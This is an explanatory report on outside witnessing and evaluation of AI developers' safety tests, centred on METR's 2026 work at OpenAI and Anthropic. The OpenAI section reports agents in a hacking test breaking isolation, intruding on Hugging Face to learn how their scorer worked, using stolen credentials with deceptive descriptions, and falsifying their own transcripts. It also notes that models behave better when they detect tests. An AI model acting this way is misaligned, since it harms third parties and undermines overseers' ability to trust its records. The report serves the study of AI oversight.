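# Can outside bodies witness an AI developer's own safety tests?

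## What it means to witness a developer's own safety test

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the most capable AI models and also test them for danger. Their staff check whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or build a biological weapon, whether it lies or does things nobody asked for, and whether its safeguards hold. The company usually reports the results itself, in a "system card" that accompanies the new model. Outside organisations test some models too, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes a field with no common rules on how outsiders work with the companies or what their reports must include. Government institutes in Britain and the United States also test models, so the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) slightly overstates the case when it says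 that safety claims rest entirely on tests that companies produce or on vendors that companies select. The American institute, however, works under voluntary agreements with the developers, as Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*.

Witnessing is one possible remedy for developers judging their own safety tests. A witness is an outside party who observes a test, or examines its original records, and attests whether the developer carried it out and reported it correctly. The developer still runs the test, and whether it also still judges its own work depends on how much of that work the witness sees.

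### Two meanings of "pilot"

A developer-run safety pilot is a time-limited trial that a developer runs on its own systems. Companies use the word "pilot" for trials of a safety measure and for trials of a way to assess safety, and a trial can be one without being the other.

Suppose a lab has thousands of AI agents writing code and operating computers inside its network with little supervision. The lab builds a monitor, a second AI system that reads what the agents do and raises an alarm when one of them does something forbidden, such as copying a password file. To test this safety measure, the lab's security team spends four weeks planting forbidden actions among the ordinary ones and counts how many the monitor catches. The example is invented, but labs do have such systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models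 can do, will assess monitoring as part of its work on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards).

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a trial of the other sort. Six people from Apollo, an organisation that studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors in training, evaluations and internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. The pilot tests both the models and the arrangement that gives Apollo access. The arrangement could work well and still reveal alarming behaviour, or Apollo could find nothing because the arrangement was poor. An announcement that "the pilot succeeded" is therefore unclear unless the company explains what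 it was testing.

Both kinds of trial need a safety claim, which is a statement that evidence could show to be false, and a pass mark, which is the result that counts as success. Someone has to set the pass mark before the test begins. For the monitor, the claim might be that it catches at least 90% of planted forbidden actions. A pass mark for an access arrangement is harder to write, because outsiders may not know what they failed to see.

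### Six outsiders at one trial

Several kinds of outsider could turn up at the monitor trial, each with a different job.

| Role | Work in the monitor trial | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Witness | Watches the security team plant the actions, or reads the original logs, and attests that the lab's account matches | Whether the test was a good one |
| Evaluator | Designs and runs separate attacks on the monitor | Whether the lab's own reported test was honest |
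| Auditor | Checks records and practices against stated criteria, such as a rule that a person reviews every alarm within an hour | Anything the criteria leave out |
| Certifier | Issues a certificate that the monitor meets a published standard | Risks outside the standard, and later changes to the monitor |
| Investigator | Arrives after an agent has slipped past the monitor and reconstructs how it happened | Failures that nobody noticed |
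| Regulator | Sets binding rules and can punish the lab for breaking them | Whatever nobody reports to it |

People in the field use these words loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "verification" as confirming whether a specific claim is true, "evaluation" as measuring or analysing the properties of a model, a system or the organisation behind it, and "assessment" as either or both. The "frontier AI audit" it proposes combines verification and evaluation, with deep access to non-public information, so it covers much of what the witness, the evaluator and the auditor do separately. A witness does a narrow kind of verification, confirming a claim about the test that the public may easily mistake for a claim about the model.

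Financial auditing has the same problem, which Brundage and colleagues describe as an "expectations gap". The public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors work to a more modest mandate. The gap could be wider for AI, since even an honest test may reveal little about how a model behaves elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR how hard it is to generalise results beyond the settings of the test. Models also increasingly detect tests and may behave better during them. A witness can't prevent this, but could perhaps record whether the lab checked for it.

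The jobs in the lower half of the table differ mostly in timing and power. An investigator works backwards from an incident. METR proposes to read transcripts, interview employees and study the training conditions that might have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A certifier of AI systems has to assess a product that changes within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want certificates to expire or trigger a review when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They would leave most auditing to private bodies and have governments set minimum standards of independence, accredit the auditors and punish negligent ones.

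One organisation can hold several of these roles at different times, as METR does. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer for weeks or months, with access to internal systems and staff. Anthropic and OpenAI pledged in September 2026 to admit such evaluators. "Employee-like access" means access comparable to that of a staff member who does similar work.

### Review, witness and hold points

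Customers who order steel pipe or a road often use an inspection and test plan to settle in advance when an inspector may look at the work. The plan marks stages of the job as review, witness or hold points.

Trade sources define the first two most plainly. According to Projectmaterials' *What Is ITP?*, the inspector at a review point checks documents and records without attending. At a witness point, the manufacturer invites the inspector, and production may continue if the inspector has had notice but does not come. Hutchies' *Hold and Witness Points*, from a building contractor's quality manual, also describes the witness point as an opportunity to inspect that does not stop later work.

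Under the American regulation 10 CFR 71.121, reproduced by CustomsMobile, mandatory hold points in the inspection of packaging for radioactive material require "witnessing or inspecting by the licensee's designated representative", and work should not proceed beyond them without that person's consent. For road contracts, the Northern Territory Government's *Hold & Witness–SS Roadworks* (2022) lists the safety management plan as a hold point where the law requires such a plan. The contractor may not start work until the superintendent advises that the plan may be used.

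In the American wording, the person who releases the hold represents the licensee, the company that holds the licence. A hold point therefore guarantees that work stops for a signature, but not that the person signing is independent. An AI lab that borrowed the idea could have its own safety team sign every hold point.

In the monitor trial, a review point would require the lab to send its logs to an outsider after the four weeks. At a witness point, the lab would announce the day on which its team will plant the forbidden actions, and would go ahead even if the outsider could not attend. At a hold point, the agents would get no access to further systems until an outsider had signed off the result. Projectmaterials advises using hold points only for critical activities, since too many delay production and too few weaken quality control. A hold on every change would be unworkable for a lab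 that changes its software daily, but a hold before agents gain wider permissions or before a model's release is easier to justify.

The value of a witness point depends heavily on how much notice the witness gets. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests the biological capabilities of models, agreed with OpenAI that it would have five business days to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model before release. According to the disclosure that NPR quotes, SecureBio cut the scope of its work and then received four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio was evaluating rather than witnessing, but a witness would face the same time pressure. If a small organisation gets a few days' notice and has nobody free, its witness point becomes a review point.

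Inspectors in construction and manufacturing also tend to have more power than AI evaluators. They often act for the customer, who can make checks a term of the purchase and refuse a product that seems faulty. IOGP's *Quality Requirements for Control Valves* (2026), a specification from the oil and gas producers' association, has a binding annex on the customer's checks. AI evaluators seldom act for a customer with that power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators. Any right to stop the work would have to come from a contract or a law.

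### The five tasks inside "grading one's own work"

The complaint that labs grade their own work covers five separate tasks: setting the claim and the pass mark, running the test, scoring it, publishing the result, and acting on it. An outsider may take over one and leave the other four to the lab.

Suppose the lab plants 200 forbidden actions and has set its pass mark at 90%. The monitor catches 176, or 88%, and fails. The security team then reviews the 24 misses, decides that eight of those planted actions were badly constructed, and drops them. Now the monitor has caught 176 out of 192, or 91.7%, and passes. The team may be right about the eight. But a witness who saw the run and not the scoring could truthfully attest that the lab carried out the test as described, and the published figure would have the witness's name attached.

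The lab has similar freedom in each of the other tasks. Before the run, it can choose forbidden actions that are easy to spot. It can hold the trial three times and publish the best result, and a witness invited only to the third would not know about the first two. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the general difficulty of confirming that a company has shown its auditor every relevant system, training run and process. Even if the lab runs the trial fairly, the agents fail, and the lab reports the failure accurately, it can still give them wider access the next day.

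In the summer of 2025, according to OpenAI, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models, and both shared the results. Each developer thus let a competitor choose and run the tests, a much larger role than a witness would have. But the models were already on the market, so the exercise could not affect the decision to release them, and each company remained free to decide what to change afterwards.

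### Why people distrust self-assessment, and why labs still do it

Commercial interest is the most familiar reason to distrust a developer's own safety tests. Developers compete on capability, speed and market position while also judging whether their own products are too risky to release. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest and describe pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. The conflict matters even if nobody lies, because a team that expects to launch on Friday has reasons to interpret an ambiguous result favorably.

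Developers can report test results selectively because they control what is published. Readers of a public report often cannot tell under what conditions the developer ran a test, or whether it softened or withheld a bad finding. According to Freedom to Tinker, a Princeton research blog, Rumman Chowdhury of the nonprofit Humane Intelligence objected at a 2024 workshop to a standard practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". She was concerned about bias, and also that tests written by different companies are hard to compare.

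Even a company with perfect motives would have blind spots, because people who build a system together tend to share assumptions about how it might fail. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against blind spots as a reason to invite outsiders. Brundage and colleagues offer some evidence that outsiders help, citing government testers who found problems that developers then fixed before release. But outsiders have blind spots too. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, argues in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that evaluators need to interview employees because employees can tell them what they are missing.

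That last point is also part of the case for leaving tests with the labs, where most of the expertise is. Hatheway writes that most researchers capable of evaluating the leading systems work for the companies that build them, and that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power. She argues from this for independent checks and points to drug companies, which must run clinical trials under a regulator's framework. But the drug company still conducts the trial, so her example supports outside rules and scrutiny for a company's test better than it supports taking the test away from the company.

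The labs' other reasons are secrecy and security. A detailed account of how a safeguard works could help someone defeat it, and a full description of how a model might assist a weapons project could itself be dangerous. Giving more people access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, also creates more opportunities for theft. These are good reasons not to publish everything, but weaker reasons to keep every outsider away, since companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors, prospective buyers and hired security testers. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar methods for AI, such as letting only part of an audit team see certain files, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

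### Four questions for any outside check

Calling an outsider an "independent assessor" explains little about the arrangement. It is more useful to know who chooses and pays the outsider, what the outsider may see and publish, and what follows from a bad finding.

A developer can have some influence over an evaluator it doesn't pay, because it can choose not to invite the evaluator back. METR says it accepts no payment from AI companies, but it discloses, in a passage NPR quotes, that its free use of their products and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

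An outsider's access can range from sending a model questions and reading its answers, to seeing its reasoning traces and some internal logs, to inspecting the weights themselves. It can also include company records and staff interviews. A witness who reads logs that the lab selected must trust the lab's selection. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four assurance levels according to how much the auditor must take on trust. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company.

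Two terms are important for publication. The redaction right is a developer's contractual right to remove information from a report before it appears. What Apollo Research calls "meta-transparency" is the evaluator's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Meta-transparency makes redaction more tolerable because, if Apollo can say that it could not see or publish something and how that affects its conclusions, readers can at least discount the findings accordingly.

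The consequences of a failed test are the easiest part to leave vague. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on decisions. The White House Accord of September 2026, in which six companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, is voluntary. If a monitor fails its trial, the lab could do nothing, add a paragraph to a system card, or accept a delay while it repairs the monitor. The lab makes that choice unless an outsider controls a hold point.

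## METR's investigations inside OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

METR staff worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic in the second half of 2026. They spent six days at OpenAI investigating a hacking incident, and about eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR did not watch either company carry out a safety test, so neither investigation was witnessing in the narrow sense. But in both cases the company supplied the records and could remove information from the published account, and most witnesses would work under the same conditions.

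### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI test of hacking skill found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, carried out the investigation at OpenAI. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days on the premises. OpenAI then invited them back for 5 and 6 August, and again for 15 and 16 August. They took no payment, but they accepted free credits for running OpenAI's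 models and estimate that they used about $400,000 worth.

The investigators got much better evidence in the extra four days. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which record what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI had picked these by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that could easily miss agents active on the message board but not in the attack. After the investigators noted gaps in their second draft, OpenAI gave them an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, which it had found with a simple search for agents that used the main message board. The investigators had also thought that "PHASEONE", a word that recurred in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name, and that it usually referred to an agent that had organised much of the others' work.

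The investigators also checked whether the larger set was complete. They drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Other investigators could copy this method of testing one set of records against another. It can't fully solve the problem of completeness, though, because OpenAI supplied both sets of records, and the investigators could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

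### Reading the records with OpenAI's own model

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of text that a model processes). Three people could not read them in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These agents often directed other agents and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft figure, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, their analysis did not make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive when it used stolen credentials and gave its change to Hugging Face's code an innocent-looking description.

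Another problem is that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it, and nearly all the others ran on an internal research model that the investigators could not use. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific case of the analysis agents lying, but are not confident they would have noticed one. Any witness who relies on a developer's model to read that developer's logs has the same problem. Using another company's model would only partly help, since any model can misread a long record.

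### What the investigators could not establish

The original records at OpenAI were not entirely reliable, so a witness who follows the usual advice to ask for originals may still receive false entries. The agents under investigation had experimented with falsifying their own transcripts, and the investigators found false entries in roughly 7% of those they studied. All the falsifications they found were small and obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to find. The investigators also thought it unlikely that agents had altered the copy of the message board, but they could not rule it out, because agents had gained control of a system holding the board by the time OpenAI made the copy.

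OpenAI also set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. That excluded earlier episodes in training, where agents had used unsanctioned message boards since May, and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. Of the seven questions the investigators had to answer, six closely matched questions METR had already published for incidents of this kind. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the nature of the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour.

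The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, and whether OpenAI's planned repairs would be effective. METR had earlier called for investigations that also cover root causes, and it acknowledged that a full one could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. The six-day investigation therefore produced a detailed account of what the agents did and the reasons they wrote down. Someone deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next large test would probably care more about the excluded questions.

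Wijk and colleagues are also frank about their relationship with OpenAI. METR has an interest in staying on good terms with AI companies, and they also worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after the next incident. They say these considerations affected their judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, though they stand by their substantive conclusions.

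The redactions at OpenAI were fairly light. OpenAI could remove any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The private report had more than a hundred excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty of them to be published, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where their report notes it. OpenAI also published its own report on the incident, which the investigators did not see beforehand and did not verify.

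### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

At Anthropic, METR wanted to know how much AI was accelerating AI research. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains why this matters for safety. If a company hands much of its coding and experimentation to AI, the next model arrives sooner and does still more of the work. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement (RSI), and it leaves less time to check that each model is safe before it helps build another.

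METR worked on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about fifteen interviews. The staff time comes to roughly 140 person-days, compared with at most 18 at OpenAI, where three people worked over six days. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly for data analysis.

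METR saw a good deal of information that outsiders normally don't. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces METR's summary of the data, which covers benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute (the processing power used in training), internal surveys, headcount, how much code staff produced, and internal documents on research that AI had done on its own. The interviews excluded some particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information. Two Anthropic researchers met METR frequently, collected data, did analysis and commented on the work. METR believes that nobody at Anthropic knows more than these two about measuring the acceleration of AI R&D. Their help probably improved the assessment, but it also made METR partly dependent on employees of the company it was assessing.

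Anthropic estimated in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model that progress was 1.7 times its earlier rate. METR's figure is higher because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three recent unreleased models by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that their training runs ended between July and October. With only the public models, thezvi argues, one could still say that progress had jumped once, with Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

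METR did not cover hacking by AI agents in this assessment. The Indian Express describes METR's investigation of the year's hacking incidents as separate work.

### How METR arrived at "about twice as fast"

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. A result of 1.9 would mean that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that month as before it.

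| Estimate | Rate of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty within METR's chosen method. Changing the method gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and at the lower end Anthropic has hardly accelerated at all. The confidence interval alone therefore makes the benchmark scores look like stronger evidence of a large acceleration than they are.

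The lower figure for all developers also raises doubts about the main estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, METR offers two possible explanations for the difference: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. If the earlier figures were too low, part of the apparent acceleration could come from the starting point. METR raises a related doubt, according to Infobae, that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. The index also measures tasks that are easy to check, and models may be improving less on work that is hard to judge quickly.

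METR's overall judgement uses a slightly different baseline, from March 2024 to October 2025, and applies only to "well-specified tasks". NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within the METR team. The judgement also draws on evidence beyond the index, some of which METR considers weak. In informal Slack polls, staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them, and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

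METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration, although other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It also saw no evidence of a major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, whether in algorithms, computing power or data. But it is not confident in this finding, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times as Anthropic provided more detailed information. This supports long stays, because a team that left after a week might have published one of the earlier views.

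### The factor of 2 in Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, in which it assesses the dangers of its own models. Rodriguez describes one threshold in the company's rules as the point at which AI speeds up Anthropic's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Before reaching it, Anthropic plans to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development and make its models harder to steal.

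In the public version of its August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, 2026). It said it was less confident in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, meaning they no longer registered further improvement.

METR also read the private version of the report. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

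The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate of 1.97, which is less than 2, so a witness asked only to compare the two could have approved it. METR nevertheless concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anyone checking a company's claim against its records should therefore also ask whether the claim leaves out the company's own doubts.

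In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models as of 15 July, the report's cutoff date, was low. But it thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two findings are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger does. The disagreement about the threshold matters mainly because crossing it would require Anthropic's stronger security and monitoring measures.

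METR's estimate for October does not establish what was true in July. The figures also measure different things. In August Anthropic compared its research progress with what it would be without AI, whereas the benchmark index compares recent progress with earlier progress. If the rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without that added help would run at 1.2 times the old rate, so the added help multiplies progress by about 1.7. AI's full effect could be larger, since this calculation ignores any help it already gave in the earlier period. A threshold of "2" needs an exact definition before anyone can say whether a company has crossed it. Anthropic wrote the threshold, chose the measures and judged the result, and METR could review that judgement only afterwards.

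METR had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, when it found that the equivalent section of the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, broad questions and framing.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a lighter review of a different section, had no redactions. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, but did neither. A report without redactions may therefore mean only that its authors saw little the company needed to hide.

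### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages on the acceleration. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose whether important findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic did not redact METR's highest-level conclusions about risk, but it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Some of the removed material was so sensitive that METR had trouble describing what was missing.

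METR's public report includes a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss. KSL, Rodriguez and thezvi between them describe the following gaps:

| Subject | What the public can read | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress | The main estimates and their ranges | Material for more detailed estimates |
| AI's share of the acceleration | The figure of about 80%, with some supporting evidence | Most of the reasoning behind the figure |
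| Obstacles to further progress | METR's finding that it saw no major ones | The analysis of individual obstacles |
| Data available to METR | A summary list | The detailed description |

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check. But he wrote that an exact account of what drives the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He added that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons.

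The safety argument is plausible. If Anthropic has found methods that double the speed of research, publishing them could help its competitors do the same. But the commercial argument applies to much of the same information, and an outsider who can't see the removed passages can't tell which reason led Anthropic to remove a given passage. Neither reason explains why the answer in the public August report was firmer than the one in the private text, since Anthropic could have called the acceleration "roughly two" without revealing any research method.

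Readers can check parts of METR's report. Benchmark results for released models are public, so someone could test whether those models fit the trend METR describes. The public text also includes conflicting estimates, such as the 1.4 for all developers, which shows that METR did not publish only the figures that support its conclusion. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, which makes a gross factual error less likely, but his agreement is not independent confirmation. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and some investors may welcome news of faster progress.

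Readers have to trust METR on the unreleased models' scores, the 80% figure, the absence of major obstacles, and how to weigh the evidence. Estimates between 1.1 and 2.9 don't by themselves lead to an answer of "about 2", and the evidence METR found most persuasive is mostly missing. METR acknowledges that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it, and that the public must rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

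The longer stay at Anthropic thus gave METR far more information, but the public report is harder to check than the one on OpenAI. What METR was investigating probably explains much of the difference. At OpenAI the investigators were reconstructing a past incident from the agents' messages and actions, while at Anthropic the most useful evidence concerned research methods that a competitor could copy. Two cases are too few to tell how much the companies' attitudes contributed.

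Anthropic could reduce the need for trust without publishing everything, by letting a second organisation read the full 100 pages under the same confidentiality terms and state publicly whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions. A legislature could also demand the document, and thezvi, following a suggestion by Kelsey Piper, urges the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic. A second reader would still depend on the data Anthropic chose to provide, but would at least test METR's interpretation of it.

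McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish "in the coming weeks" its own analysis of how fast it is progressing, including where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the threshold. In that report, Anthropic will again be judging whether it has crossed a threshold that it set itself.

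## The terms on which OpenAI and Anthropic admit outside evaluators

METR negotiated each of its 2026 investigations separately, and either company could have refused. In September both companies promised a more lasting arrangement. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed embedded evaluators as the first step towards controlling the speed of AI development. He thought the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same day to match this and give independent evaluators "employee-like access".

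Taken literally, this promise of employee-like access would let an outside evaluator read staff messages, ask people questions, and come across problems that nobody had listed in advance, as an employee on a safety team can. Ten days later, OpenAI published a more guarded version. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas for assessment and seven principles, which include giving a company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. OpenAI also wanted labs and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing starts. This suits a test with a pass mark, because it stops either side from changing the test after seeing the results. It suits employee-like access less well, because an evaluator with an agreed scope can't easily follow an unexpected lead outside it.

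### What the evaluators asked for

On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories. By mid-October there were more than 200, among them Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

- Evaluators are independent of the company. It doesn't own or govern them, does no other significant business with them, and never makes payment depend on what they find.
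- Each company admits several organisations with different expertise, and lets them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the board. The company may redact only within a time limit and only to protect critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- The company can't retaliate against an unflattering conclusion, whether through the courts or by cutting off funds.
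- Evaluators get the access of the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with staff.

Some signatories work for organisations that hoped to be embedded. One is the chief executive of Transluce, a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. The letter is therefore partly one side's opening position in a negotiation. But most of its conditions would also protect the public, and many signatories are academics with no evaluation contract to win.

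The letter cites AEF-1, the Forum's voluntary standard, as an example of how to formalise such conditions. AEF-1 bars the developer from controlling the evaluator organisationally or financially, and requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest. It also includes a checklist on which evaluators record the circumstances of their work.

Miles Brundage, another signatory, directs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). The four AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which he co-wrote, measure assurance rather than independence. A fully independent evaluator could still offer little assurance if the company chose all the records the evaluator saw.

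### The argument over who controls publication

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. That was much more control than the companies' September statements had suggested. Both companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets and that evaluators would take what they had learned to a rival.

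The measures under discussion included having the lab's employees observe the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Both have an obvious security purpose, but lab staff may speak less freely with a colleague watching. And since few people are qualified for this work, the ban would make each evaluator more dependent on a single lab.

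The companies disputed parts of the account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by firms new to the work. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because a company that can remove any confidential fact doesn't need to approve the text. Reuters also saw an existing contract between a lab and an evaluation firm that bars the firm from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent.

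One of the sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. METR published its own proposal on 14 October, asking developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

### Anthropic's three tiers

According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic sorts outside evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators can challenge in public. Those in the top tier have employee-like access and publication rights similar to the middle tier's.

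METR is the only organisation in the top tier. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the METR staff as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, the problem of making models act as their developers intend. METR will publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, which Anthropic can't veto.

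CNA says METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture, while UA.News lists these among the things Anthropic may remove from METR's reports. The difference matters for architecture, because an evaluator who has seen a model's design can use it to reach a conclusion even if the details stay secret.

METR's heavily redacted report on the acceleration of Anthropic's research came out three weeks after this announcement, but it is a poor test of the new terms because Anthropic still had the broader redaction right. The narrower right will be much more useful if it lets METR publish evidence about research methods than if Anthropic can count most of those methods as "architecture".

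SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, after a published pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic says it will then consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic justifies deep access by saying it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it needs outsiders who can see the evidence and report reasoned conclusions. That argument applies equally to biology. If an evaluator needs the company's permission to publish, the public has little protection against the company withholding an inconvenient result.

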